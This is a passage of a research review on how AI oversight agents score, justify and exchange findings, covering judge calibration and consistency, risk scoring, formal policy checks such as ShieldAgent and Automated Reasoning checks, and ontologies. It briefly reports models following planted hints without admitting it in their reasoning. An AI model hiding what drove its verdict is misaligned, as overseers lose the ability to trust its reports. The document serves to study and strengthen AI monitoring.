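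Corrections fitted on one task often fail on another. Afrin and Shihab had judges score answers on eight tasks, including maths, code and summaries, then applied corrections fitted on one task to another. With eight small open models, Platt scaling borrowed from another task made the scores worse than no correction in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling fitted on just 16 labelled examples from the new task made them worse in 9%. Part of that difference came from using a simpler method, since temperature scaling borrowed from another task made scores worse in 13% of cases. Even the best correction only reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.393 to 0.254. Each task had only 40 questions, so the individual results are noisy.

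Afrin and Shihab also prove that a correction method isn't guaranteed to work if it has only unlabelled cases from the new task. If all the new conversations look identical to the method, it must give the same number whether a quarter or three-quarters of them contain leaks, so it will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of those situations. An operator who moves the privacy evaluator from customer support to a hospital will therefore need some labelled hospital conversations, or a good reason to believe that its scores mean the same thing there.

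Tests of safety filters are closer to oversight. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate filters it tested, but their confidence was less reliable than that of a newer design, which had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0875. *UniGuard* (2026) found that an uncalibrated filter's confidence varied with how a case was presented, such as in a chat or as an agent's actions.

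*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a filter that only outputs a label with one that reasons first. The label-only filter had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, which scaling with a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. In the reasoning filter, 99.8% of the scores were at zero or one. This complicates the advice to let a model reason before it fills in a finding. The reasons it writes may almost determine the verdict, so the probability of the verdict word reveals little about how doubtful the case was. The operator would have to get the score another way, for example by asking the model to state a probability and calibrating the answers.

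### Does the same judge give the same score twice?

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models judge the same pairs of answers 50 times each, on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the same model's majority verdict, and on about 28% of the tasks, more than a fifth differed. It took 11 votes, on average, to match the 50-vote majority with 95% probability. Setting the model's randomness to zero reduced the inconsistency but didn't remove it.

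These figures probably overstate the problem for clear-cut cases, because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality. The order of the answers also varied randomly between trials, and one judge significantly favoured whichever came first, so some of the changes may be due to the order.

Making a model's scores more consistent does not necessarily make them more accurate. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three models judge three times whether summaries matched their sources. The models' agreement with themselves, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.33 to 0.79, all below the usual standard of 0.8. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Taking the majority of three runs raised the best model's accuracy from 79.4% to 80.6%. Turning off that model's randomness removed the visible variation but did not improve its accuracy, which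 was 79.2%.

Raw agreement can also be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six models whether AI answers were safe, then repeated the question with the conversations translated into five languages. For advice in regulated fields such as finance and for automated decisions, Command-A agreed with itself 98.67% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09. Nearly all its verdicts were the same, so they would mostly have matched by chance.

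The judges also applied different standards. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the answers in this group unsafe, on the grounds that an AI system shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges mostly didn't. Running each judge more times would not resolve that disagreement.

Other tests found more stable judges. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), nearly all the measures used to grade records of agents' work had an alpha above 0.70, and concrete criteria such as efficient execution were the most stable. *MÖVE* (2026) repeated each judgement ten times for samples of 200 cases and found that the averages hardly changed. Individual scores can still vary when the average is steady, which matters because each finding concerns a single case.

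### Experts with a shared scoring standard

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a test of whether a detailed standard makes people's scores comparable. It rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. An analyst answers eight questions, such as whether an attack needs action by a user, and a fixed formula converts the answers into a score.

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who used CVSS at work and had 6.5 years' experience on average. Each rated four of eight common flaws. For one flaw, in which an attacker stores malicious code on a web page, 58% answered that an attack needs a user's action, and agreement was almost nil. Respondents also split about 60 to 40 for every flaw on Scope, which is whether the flaw affects anything beyond the vulnerable component.

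Nine months later, 59 of them rated two of the same flaws again. For 68% of these people, at least one flaw moved to a different severity category, such as from medium to high. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed category.

Experience made no measurable difference, but people who consulted the official documents while rating did better. About 30% of the raters had never read them. Language models may have an advantage because an operator can put the whole standard in the prompt every time. That wouldn't resolve cases where the standard is unclear, and some of the relevant guidance was spread over several documents.

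The results don't represent CVSS as a whole, because Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experts had already called problematic and the participants worked from short descriptions. CVSS 4.0, released in late 2023, also removed the Scope metric. Still, a shared formula evidently does little to make scores consistent if people disagree about the inputs. Although the organisation behind CVSS warns that it measures severity, not risk, 56% of the participants used it in risk assessments.

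### Risk matrices and converted scales

Organisations often combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a table that assigns a priority to each pair of ratings. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed that these tables can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, and questioned whether they improve decisions.

For example, a simple matrix might call a risk "low" if probability and severity are both below 0.5, "medium" if one is above and "high" if both are. A harm with probability 0.4 and severity 0.35 has an expected harm of 0.14 and counts as low. A harm with probability 0.65 and severity 0.10 has an expected harm of only 0.065 but counts as medium. If severity always equals 0.75 minus probability, every "medium" risk is smaller than every "low" one. Cox's warning is strongest in cases like this, where more frequent harms are less severe.

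Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that a risk matrix can agree better with the underlying numbers if its designer follows certain rules, such as never letting a top-priority cell share an edge with a lowest-priority one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) instead recommends replacing matrices with measured quantities and probability distributions.

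Talbot (2018) accepts many of the criticisms but argues that risk matrices help people in workshops discuss risks and focus on the most important ones. In a separate reply, Talbot objects that the critics ignore how people use the matrix. This is a reasonable defence of using matrices in meetings, but it is weaker for oversight agents that exchange scores automatically. These agents can easily send probability and severity as separate numbers, and they don't hold a discussion that might catch a bad ranking.

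Converting between scales creates similar errors. OASIS publishes tables for converting other scales to and from STIX's 0-to-100 confidence field. "High" converts to 85, and any number from 70 to 100 converts to "High", so a sender's 72 becomes 85 if it is converted to "High" and back. The security company EclecticIQ uses the same bands when it imports data, though its software also keeps the original number (*STIX 2.1 Common Properties*).

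Converting a score between scales can also change its meaning. One of the scales is the Admiralty code, which intelligence services use to grade reports. Under the published tables, "High" becomes 85, which the Admiralty table translates as "Confirmed by other sources". A participant on an OASIS mailing list objected to this kind of conversion in 2016, because there may have been no confirmation. Similarly, "Low" becomes 15, which translates as "Improbable", so an evaluator with little evidence of a leak would appear to be reporting that there probably wasn't one.

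Another participant, Maroney, hoped that a common numeric scale would let receivers add, average and weight different sources' opinions. A common scale makes these calculations possible but doesn't make the opinions comparable. *AIS Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, is a better precedent because it explains how CISA bases its scores on whether information is confirmed, logical and consistent with other information. Receivers can then judge whether to treat CISA's scores like their own.

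### Which rule should combine the scores?

How to combine risk scores depends first on whether they concern the same event. If one agent reports a 0.8 probability of a privacy leak and another reports a 0.1 probability of an unrelated harm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82. Averaging the scores, as in Kurishita's formula, would hide the likely leak.

Averaging is more defensible when two reports cover the same event. The average of 0.8 and 0.7 is 0.75, which is reasonable if the evaluators read the same evidence and differ only through random error. If their evidence is independent and they both assumed a 1% prior, 0.75 is far too low.

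Taking the maximum score protects against an evaluator that misses something, but false alarms accumulate. If ten evaluators each wrongly and independently flag 5% of harmless conversations, about 40% of harmless conversations will get at least one flag. The maximum also gives the most influence to whichever agent overstates risk the most.

A weighted vote counts some agents more than others. If each agent's weight is its own stated confidence, overconfident agents gain influence. For example, two evaluators that vote "leak" at 0.95 (total 1.9) beat three that vote "no leak" at 0.6 (total 1.8). Weights based on past accuracy would be safer. Tian and colleagues propose giving all the judges' verdicts and reasons to another language model and letting it decide. They report better calibration, but the decision then depends on that model.

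The odds product is correct when the scores are calibrated, the priors are known and the evidence is independent, but it fails badly otherwise. With a 1% prior, counting the same 0.8 finding three times would give a combined probability of 0.999998. A single score of exactly zero would cancel all the evidence from the other evaluators, which is a serious flaw if one of them is a reasoning filter that outputs almost only zeros and ones.

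Evaluators that share a base model or a transcript usually produce evidence that is partly independent and partly duplicated. The receiver can allow for this by raising each likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1. In the 1% example, powers of 1 treat the reports as independent evidence and give 0.999, while powers of ½ treat them as two readings of the same evidence and give 0.75. Finding the right power requires labelled cases that both evaluators have scored. Until those exist, the intervention agent can calculate the result at both extremes. If it suspends a model at 0.7, both results lead to suspension and the overlap doesn't matter. If its threshold is 0.9, only the result that assumes independence leads to suspension, so the agent should ask for new evidence or refer the case to a person.

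## Can justifications be written in logic and checked by the receiver?

When the scores leave a case undecided, the intervention agent has to look at the evaluator's reasons. The example finding says in free text that the reply gives one customer's diagnosis to another. A person or a language model can compare that sentence with the transcript, but ordinary code can't work out what the sentence claims or whether the claim amounts to a breach of the company's policy. Free text can also contain instructions to a language model that reads it, and encryption doesn't prevent this, because the receiver still decrypts whatever the sender wrote.

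### Do stated reasons match the real ones?

The reason a language model gives may not be what produced its verdict. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. A common test adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews this work and reports that models frequently follow the hint without mentioning it. It also cites a 2026 finding that reasoning can be "performative", meaning the model keeps writing steps long after it has settled on an answer.

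Reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, though the comparison used only one kind of hint on one benchmark. An evaluator that looks for a diagnosis in a short reply may not need to reason at all, so it could easily decide first and write its justification afterwards.

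An audit agent can test a particular reason. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes changing the factors listed as decisive in a model's explanation and checking whether its answer changes as its reasoning implies. Suppose the evaluator's stated reason for flagging the reply is that the recipient wasn't the patient's carer. The audit agent could resubmit the transcript with the recipient registered as a carer. If the score stays at 0.8, the stated reason wasn't decisive. Each test needs another run of the evaluator, so this suits spot checks better than routine use.

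The intervention agent only needs to determine whether a leak happened, and a true reason can establish that even if the evaluator reached its verdict some other way. The agent therefore has to check whether the reason is true and whether it supports the conclusion, and logic helps with the second check.

### From English to logic

Of the options Kurishita lists, controlled natural language is the closest to free text. The privacy rule might read: "If a reply states a customer's diagnosis, and a person receives the reply, and that person is not the customer, and that person is not the customer's registered carer, then the reply breaches the policy." Because the grammar and vocabulary are fixed, a program can parse the sentence in only one way.

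*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues at Amazon, describes a system that uses this kind of language in the opposite direction. The software stores rules in logic and turns them into "structured English" using templates such as "if … then …". Reviewers who don't read logic can then check the rules, and this step doesn't involve a language model that could invent content. Oversight agents could similarly exchange logic and show people the template text.

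In predicate logic, the privacy rule is:

∀r ∀p ∀q [States(r, p) ∧ Receives(q, r) ∧ q ≠ p ∧ ¬Carer(q, p) → Breach(r)]

It applies to every reply r and all people p and q. If r states p's diagnosis, q receives r, q is not p, and q is not p's carer, then r is a breach. The evaluator supplies the facts:

| Fact | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| States(reply-7, Ana) | The evaluator's reading of transcript S-1042 |
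| Receives(Ben, reply-7) | The support platform's delivery log |
| Ben ≠ Ana | Customer accounts |
| ¬Carer(Ben, Ana) | The register of carers |

To check the conclusion, Breach(reply-7), the intervention agent takes the rule from its own copy of the policy, in case the sender has altered the rule. It substitutes reply-7, Ana and Ben for r, p and q, and looks for each condition among the facts. All four are there, so the conclusion follows. If the evaluator had left out the fact about carers, the check would fail at that condition, and the intervention agent could ask for the missing fact.

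Longer justifications chain several such steps together. Checking a finished derivation is usually much easier than finding one, so the evaluator should send the steps as well as the conclusion. The check is equally reliable whichever model wrote the steps. *Position: Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) warns that this guarantee is lost if the checker is a language model, because a language model will sometimes approve bad steps.

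A partly verified justification is still useful. *Prove What You Can* (2026) separately translates each step of a model's derivation into logic and checks it with a theorem prover. The method sets aside steps it can't prove, without counting them against the model. The share of steps that pass predicts how reliable the answer is.

### What the check can't cover

A valid derivation shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premise "the reply states Ana's diagnosis" is true. If the reply says that Ana's insulin will arrive on Friday, it names no illness, but most readers would infer diabetes. A classifier or a person has to decide, without help from the rule, whether that counts as stating a diagnosis.

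Any doubt about the premises also carries over to the conclusion. If the evaluator is 80% sure that the reply states the diagnosis, the register is 95% likely to be right about Ben, and the other two facts are certain, the probability that all four are true is between 75% and 80%. The figure depends on how often the two errors occur together. A finding should therefore attach the evaluator's 0.8 to the premise it concerns, so that nobody takes a valid proof to mean that a breach is certain.

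In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) of IBM measured how much this limits the benefit of logic. A language model translated each written policy into a logic program once. For every query, another model extracted the relevant facts without seeing the policy, and a solver worked out the answer. On airline baggage fees, the three larger models scored 94–100% with this method, but no model scored above 38% when it read the policy and answered directly.

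Logic made almost no difference when a model had to classify workplace messages as safe or unsafe (it scored 93–97% with logic and 95–96% without). The rules were simple, such as not working under the influence of drugs, so extracting the relevant fact from a message took the same judgement as classifying it. A privacy finding combines both kinds of question. Deciding whether Ben is Ana's carer is like applying the baggage rules, but deciding whether a remark about insulin reveals a diagnosis is like classifying the workplace messages.

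The income tax results show a different limit, as all four models scored 31% with the logic program, although one was much smaller than the others. The identical scores suggest that the main fault was in the shared program. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translated policies had gaps.

### Duties that arise after a violation

Georg Henrik von Wright introduced modern deontic logic in 1951. It adds operators for duties, such as O(x), which means that x is obligatory. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, O(¬x), and a permission is the absence of a prohibition, ¬O(¬x). In the standard version, O(x) is true if x holds in every ideal situation. Let d mean that the support model discloses the diagnosis. A finding can then include two separate claims, that O(¬d) applied and that d happened, which together make up the violation.

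Oversight also needs rules for what to do next, such as "do not disclose; if you disclose, notify the patient". A duty that arises only when someone violates another duty is called a contrary-to-duty obligation. In 1963 Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic can't handle such duties properly. Chisholm's paradox needs one more rule, which here could be not to send a notification if there was no disclosure, because a false alarm would frighten patients. With n for notifying, the four statements are:

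- O(¬d): the model must not disclose
- O(¬d → ¬n): it must be the case that, without a disclosure, there is no notification
- d → O(n): if the model discloses, someone must notify the patient
- d: the model disclosed

The two rules that start with O imply O(¬n), because an ideal situation has no disclosure and therefore no notification. The fact that a disclosure happened, together with the notification rule, implies O(n). Standard deontic logic doesn't allow both, since n and ¬n can't both be true in the same situation. The four statements contradict each other even though each is reasonable, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the intervention agent could prove both that it must suspend the model and that it must not.

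Writing the notification rule as O(d → n) removes the contradiction, but the agent can then no longer conclude that it must notify anyone. The new formula also adds nothing to the ban on disclosure. Under the ban, ideal situations contain no disclosures, so the ban already implies the formula, just as it implies "if you disclose, publish the whole record".

Removing the rule about false alarms may not help either. If n means truthfully telling the patient about a disclosure, then the disclosure, d, must occur whenever n does, so an obligation to notify would imply an obligation to disclose.

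These duties are common in regulation. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds them in the EU's AI Act, including some that fall on a different party from the one that broke the rule. For example, if an organisation that certifies AI systems fails to meet its obligations, its supervising authority takes on a new duty. Similarly, the support model's disclosure creates a duty for the intervention agent.

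One solution is dyadic deontic logic, which builds the condition into the obligation. O(n | d) means that notifying is obligatory given a disclosure. The logic ranks situations instead of dividing them into ideal and non-ideal. The best has no disclosure and no notification, the next best has a disclosure followed by a notification, and a disclosure without a notification is worse. The ban on disclosure holds because the best situation has no disclosure, and the duty to notify holds because the best situation with a disclosure includes a notification.

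The agent still has to determine when a conditional duty takes effect. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) uses Carmo and Jones's deontic logic, which has separate operators for primary obligations, which describe what should ideally happen, and actual obligations, which apply once a violation has occurred. After a leak, the primary obligation not to disclose still holds, so the audit agent can record a breach. The intervention agent can then act on the actual obligation, which is to notify.

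### Exceptions and conflicting duties

Duties can also conflict when nobody has done anything wrong. One rule might forbid disclosing a diagnosis, while another requires telling an ambulance crew about it if the patient's life is at risk. Standard deontic logic again produces a contradiction. In defeasible logics, a rule holds unless a stronger one overrides it, so the policy's author can give the emergency rule priority. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) works through a similar case, in which you ought not to kill the dog Fido, but ought to if Fido is attacking a child.

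The author has to set these priorities, but written policies often omit them. In the baggage test, 94 of the 300 queries had more than one permissible answer because the policy didn't specify which bag travelled free. Nair and colleagues told the solver to choose the cheapest option. An intervention agent with no such instruction should send the case to a person.

Exceptions cause problems even without deontic operators. A register of carers doesn't list everyone who isn't a carer. With answer set programming, the method that Nair and colleagues used, a program can treat Ben as not a carer unless a record shows otherwise, and withdraw that conclusion if such a record is added. Classical logic can't do this, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion.

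Many policy checkers use SMT solvers, which use classical logic to test whether a set of formulas can all be true together. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) compared SMT with answer set programming on a benchmark that requires withdrawing conclusions. A language model scored 92.9% with an answer set solver and 35.8% with an SMT solver, where guessing would score 33.3%. SMT did better on some constraint puzzles. An author can also write exceptions directly into a classical rule, as with the carer condition, but then has to edit the rule whenever somebody finds another exception.

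More expressive logics take more computation. No algorithm can answer every question in full predicate logic, so practical systems restrict the language or stop after a time limit. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* translates its dyadic logics into higher-order logic, which is more expressive still, so a search for a proof may never finish. Among defeasible logics, general default logic is believed to take more computation than ordinary propositional logic, but Michael Maher showed in 2001 that an algorithm can compute all the conclusions of a simpler defeasible logic in time proportional to the size of the rule set.

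Running the solver on a single finding may take little computation. Answer set programs can grow exponentially when the solver substitutes every possible value into every rule, but each query in Nair and colleagues' tests involved only a few values, and the solver added no noticeable delay to the language model's response.

### Systems that check behaviour against written policies

Several teams have built tools that translate a written policy into formal rules and check an AI system against them. Their results show how well the translation works, although the tools aren't designed for oversight agents that send each other findings.

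*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) describes an oversight agent for AI systems that use websites. GPT-4o extracts rules from documents such as company handbooks and writes them in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. When the supervised agent acts, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules and uses models and other tools to decide whether each condition in them is true. It then formally checks the action against the rules and reports any that the action broke.

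In tests with two kinds of attack, ShieldAgent's verdicts were about 91% accurate, compared with about 75% for GPT-4o when it read the policy and judged the same runs. The difference was larger for identifying the rules that the agent had broken, which matters most for a justification. ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of them, while GPT-4o alone identified 31.5%. But ShieldAgent took more than 30 seconds per case, while GPT-4o took 6 or 7. Because some extracted rules may be wrong, ShieldAgent gives each rule a learned weight, so its final verdict is a probability estimate rather than a proof.

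Google's *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) produces program code instead of logical rules. A language model writes a policy function and the conditions it must satisfy. The system asks the user about ambiguities, tests the function, and then uses a program verifier to prove that the code meets the conditions. Before each action, a language model extracts the values the function needs.

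In the main benchmark, no attack succeeded against either VeriGuard or a plain language model that checked compliance with the same policy. But agents protected by VeriGuard completed more of their legitimate tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they completed 63.3%, compared with 40.2% under the plain model. Formal verification may explain only part of this gain. The rate was 44.6% when VeriGuard just stopped the offending tool call, and most of the gain came from also letting the agent make a new plan. Miculicich and colleagues add that the proof is only as good as the conditions, which a person has to check.

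The security company Sondera reports broad coverage but did not measure usefulness. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026), it translated an 88-rule policy for medical-records agents into Cedar, a language for access rules. An earlier team had hand-coded only 23 of the 88. When Sondera replayed recorded runs of ordinary tasks, its rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

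Two of the rules triggered most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before making a change. The agents may have broken these rules, but in a replay they couldn't respond to a block by asking for confirmation, so the result doesn't show whether the policy is workable. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers turn off protections that are too strict.

Amazon sells the most thoroughly documented system. Its Automated Reasoning checks translate a policy into logical rules, and people can then review and correct them. To check a chatbot's answer, three language models each translate it into premises and a conclusion. If the translations agree, an SMT solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the policy. An and colleagues, who work mostly at Amazon, tested 563 answers three times each, using policies that nobody had reviewed:

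| Method | Invalid answers approved | Valid answers approved | Approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, three translations must agree | 1.8% | 14.9% | 94.4% |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 4.8% | 28.0% | 92.2% |
| Three language-model judges, unanimous | 5.4% | 32.4% | 92.4% |
| One language-model judge with extended thinking | 8.8% | 55.0% | 92.7% |

The strictest setting approved the fewest invalid answers of these four methods, but it also failed to approve 85% of the valid ones. When it approved an answer, it was only slightly more likely to be right than a language-model judge was.

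Amazon's claim of "up to 99% accuracy", in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), is harder to interpret. In the benchmark, ordinary accuracy was 42.4%. The figure above 99% was "soundness", which An and colleagues define as 1 minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals. The system made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, so its soundness was 99.4%. A system that approved nothing would score 100%, so they also report the share of valid answers approved.

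They argue that a wrong approval does more harm in a regulated business than a referral to staff. That is reasonable for a refund chatbot, but for an oversight agent the harm depends on what it is approving. If the intervention agent can act only after the check confirms a breach, a check that fails to confirm 85% of genuine breaches would leave most leaks unaddressed. It would be safer to require replies to pass the check before they are released, though this would hold back many harmless ones.

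### How translation goes wrong

According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a model that translates policy into logic may omit a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support, or misstate a condition. Omitting the carer exception from the privacy rule would make the evaluator report legitimate replies. Omitting q ≠ p would make it report the support model for telling Ana her own diagnosis. Either way, the derivation would pass the intervention agent's check, because both agents would be using the same wrong rule.

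Translation errors often occur when a rule and its exception are in different parts of a document. An and colleagues give the example of an airline policy that begins by refusing refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but later grants them to passengers who were denied boarding. The translation turned both into absolute rules, so the system classified a correct answer about denied boarding as impossible. Reviewing this policy took several hours and raised the share of valid answers that the system approved from 25% to 45.5%, while reducing wrong approvals from two to none. However, there were only 62 test cases, and the reviewers had used some of them while making corrections.

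Ambiguous text is harder to detect because a model may choose one meaning without flagging the ambiguity, as *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) warns. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) found ambiguities and inconsistencies even in existing benchmarks for translation into temporal logic, and removed 48% of their data as a result.

Error rates vary with the task and the model. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026), Hou, Erata and colleagues trained a small model to translate English into logic, and its first attempt was equivalent to the reference formula 44% of the time. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) reports that people who inspected 108 translated proof steps found 83.3% of them accurate. Larger models probably do better than Hou and colleagues' small one, but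 *DeonticBench* (2026) reports that even frontier models were weak on the difficult parts of its 6,232 tasks about tax, baggage, immigration and housing rules.

One way to catch errors is to translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and then compare the two formulas. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) tested this on 227 rules from Texas statutes. The formulas can still match if the first translation drops an exception and the English version accurately describes the mistaken rule, so the method includes a separate check on meaning.

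*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), from Amazon, takes a different approach. Its example is the requirement that all requests to a payment service "must be authenticated". A language model might translate this as requiring mutual TLS, mutual TLS plus a signed token, or any valid credential. A solver orders these candidates from strictest to loosest. The search starts from a strict candidate that meets the requirement and moves to looser ones a step at a time. At each step, another model decides whether the extra cases the looser rule allows would still meet the requirement. The search stops at the loosest rule that passes.

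Only a wrong acceptance in this search can let a violation through, because a wrong refusal just leaves the rule too strict. In 20 cases that experts judged, the method never chose a rule that was too loose, while choosing the most common translation gave a rule that was too loose in five. When Acar and Goldweber removed the ordering and asked about each candidate separately, five choices were too loose and six cases ended with no rule. They also confirmed that the full method made at least three unsafe choices among another 152 requirements.

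### When is a formal justification worth the cost?

Formal justifications are most useful when the premises come from records and many findings use the same rule. People can then review the rule's translation into logic once, and each finding needs only the rule's identifier and version, the facts with their sources, and the steps of the inference. Formal justifications help more when a wrong decision is hard to reverse, or when two organisations may later disagree about whether a suspension was justified.

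A proof adds little when the main question is whether a passage reveals a diagnosis. The evaluator would do better to quote or point to the passage, explain its reading in free text and give a calibrated probability. It can still use logic for the remaining conditions, such as who received the reply. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* shows the danger of relying on a proof alone. A policy with no variable for forged documents might accept a student's claim to an extension when the doctor's note supporting it is fake.

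Some policies are too complicated for a solver but still consist of many small decisions. Mazza and Levi's *SCOPE* (2026) translates such policies into ordinary Python code that sends narrow questions to small language models and combines the answers. Their company, Plurai, reports accuracy comparable to frontier reasoning models, with more stable verdicts at a lower cost. The method has no formal guarantees, but the program records each question, the exact text it was about and the answer. A receiving agent with the same code could replay the record to confirm the verdict, and send any doubtful question to a different model or a person.

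Checking a justification written in logic always depends on both agents having a suitable predicate for each fact and using it in the same way. The main obstacle to formalising driving law in *NeuroSTAR* was that the vocabulary lacked some of the basic statements needed to build the formulas.

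## What does a shared ontology add to a shared format?

A schema can check that a finding's category is on an approved list, but it doesn't specify what that category implies. Suppose the privacy evaluator reports a `MedicalRecordDisclosure`, and the intervention agent's privacy rule covers every `PersonalDataDisclosure`. The message is valid and the rule should apply, but a program that only compares labels won't find a match.

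### From word list to ontology

A word list gives the agents a fixed set of labels, so the receiver can reject a misspelled or invented term. A taxonomy also places narrower terms under broader ones. If medical-record disclosure is listed under personal-data disclosure, the receiver can apply a rule about personal-data disclosure to it. An ontology also records other relationships, such as what information a disclosure reveals, so a program can work out where a term belongs even if nobody has classified it.

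*A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (Gruber, 1993) gives the usual definition: "An ontology is an explicit specification of a conceptualization." A conceptualization is the set of objects, concepts and relations that people assume to exist in some area. Gruber thought that AI systems could share knowledge only if they agreed on the format of statements, the protocol for exchanging them, and their content. In the example finding, the schema covers the format, the `act` field covers part of the protocol, and the ontology covers the content.

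Under Gruber's approach, an agent conforms to an ontology if its observable behaviour is logically consistent with the definitions, regardless of how it works internally. This avoids Wooldridge's objection to FIPA's messages, because nobody has to inspect an agent's beliefs. For example, if the evaluator reports a disclosure to a third party and names the patient as the recipient, an audit agent can detect the contradiction from the message alone.

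The guarantee covers only consistency. An evaluator could report nothing and still be consistent with every definition, and Gruber noted that a common ontology doesn't determine which questions an agent will answer. He also left open how groups agree on the definitions, and called the usefulness of common ontologies a hypothesis.

### An inference the sender never stated

The Resource Description Framework (RDF), a W3C standard, represents data as triples of subject, predicate and object. The finding could contain these:

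```
event-31   type          MedicalRecordDisclosure
event-31   disclosedBy   support-model
event-31   recipient     Ben
event-31   concerns      Ana
```

In real RDF, most of these names would be full identifiers that look like web addresses, so that one company's `recipient` can't be confused with another's. The agents can still send JSON by using JSON-LD, a variant that adds a table mapping each field name to its identifier.

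As *Ontology Enabled Hybrid Modeling and Simulation* (2025) explains, the current Web Ontology Language, OWL 2, extends RDF. It lets an author define classes of things and the relations between them. Its basis is description logic, a family of logics that mostly use a restricted part of predicate logic so that programs can always work out the answer. The two agents might share three statements:

1. MedicalRecordDisclosure ⊑ Disclosure ⊓ ∃reveals.MedicalRecord
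2. MedicalRecord ⊑ PersonalData
3. Disclosure ⊓ ∃reveals.PersonalData ⊑ PersonalDataDisclosure

The symbol ⊑ means "is a kind of", ⊓ means "and", and ∃reveals.MedicalRecord means "reveals at least one medical record".

The intervention agent passes the finding and these statements to a reasoner, a program that derives their consequences. Statement 1 implies that event-31 is a disclosure that reveals some medical record, though the finding doesn't identify which. Statement 2 implies that this record is personal data. Statement 3 then implies that event-31 is a personal-data disclosure, so the privacy rule and any duty it creates apply. The reasoner can derive this even though the evaluator never mentioned personal data and nobody had written down that medical-record disclosures are a kind of personal-data disclosure.

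A shared ontology helps most when the vocabulary grows. If a developer adds a term for disclosing a voice recording and states that voice recordings are personal data, an existing rule on disclosing personal data covers the new term without any change.

A conclusion derived from a false report can be false. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends linking concepts to observations, timestamps and provenance.

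The EU project SPECIAL used the same kind of inference to check compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. *Real Time Reasoning in OWL2 for GDPR Compliance* (Bonatti, Ioffredo and colleagues, 2020) describes how both a person's consent and a company's use of data were encoded as OWL classes. The use complies if its class falls entirely within the class the person consented to. For example, consent to use contact details for billing would cover an email address if the ontology states that email addresses are contact details.

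### What a missing statement means

Suppose the company's policy treats a disclosure as a breach only if the patient didn't consent, and the finding doesn't mention consent. OWL uses the open-world assumption, which treats a missing fact as unknown, not false. The reasoner can't conclude that Ana consented or that she didn't, so it never applies the breach rule.

A program that makes the closed-world assumption would treat the data as complete and conclude that Ana didn't consent. It might then suspend the support model over a disclosure she had agreed to. The closed-world assumption is reasonable for a complete register of consents, but not for a finding whose sender may not have checked the register.

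Even if the ontology's OWL statements require every disclosure to have a consent status, the reasoner reports no error when the finding has none. It infers that a status exists but is unknown.

The Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL), another W3C standard, fills this gap. Oudshoorn, Ortiz and Šimkus (2025), in *SHACL validation in the presence of ontologies*, describe OWL as a way to infer facts from incomplete data and SHACL as a way to check data that the validator treats as complete. A SHACL rule is called a shape, and this one requires a consent status:

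```
:DisclosureShape
  a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass :PersonalDataDisclosure ;
  sh:property [
    sh:path :consentStatus ;
    sh:minCount 1 ;
    sh:in ( :given :notGiven :notChecked )
  ] .
```

A personal-data disclosure with no consent status now fails validation, and the intervention agent can return it to the evaluator. The value `notChecked` works like EARL's "can't tell". The evaluator can use it to report that it hasn't checked the consent status, and the intervention agent can then query the consent register.

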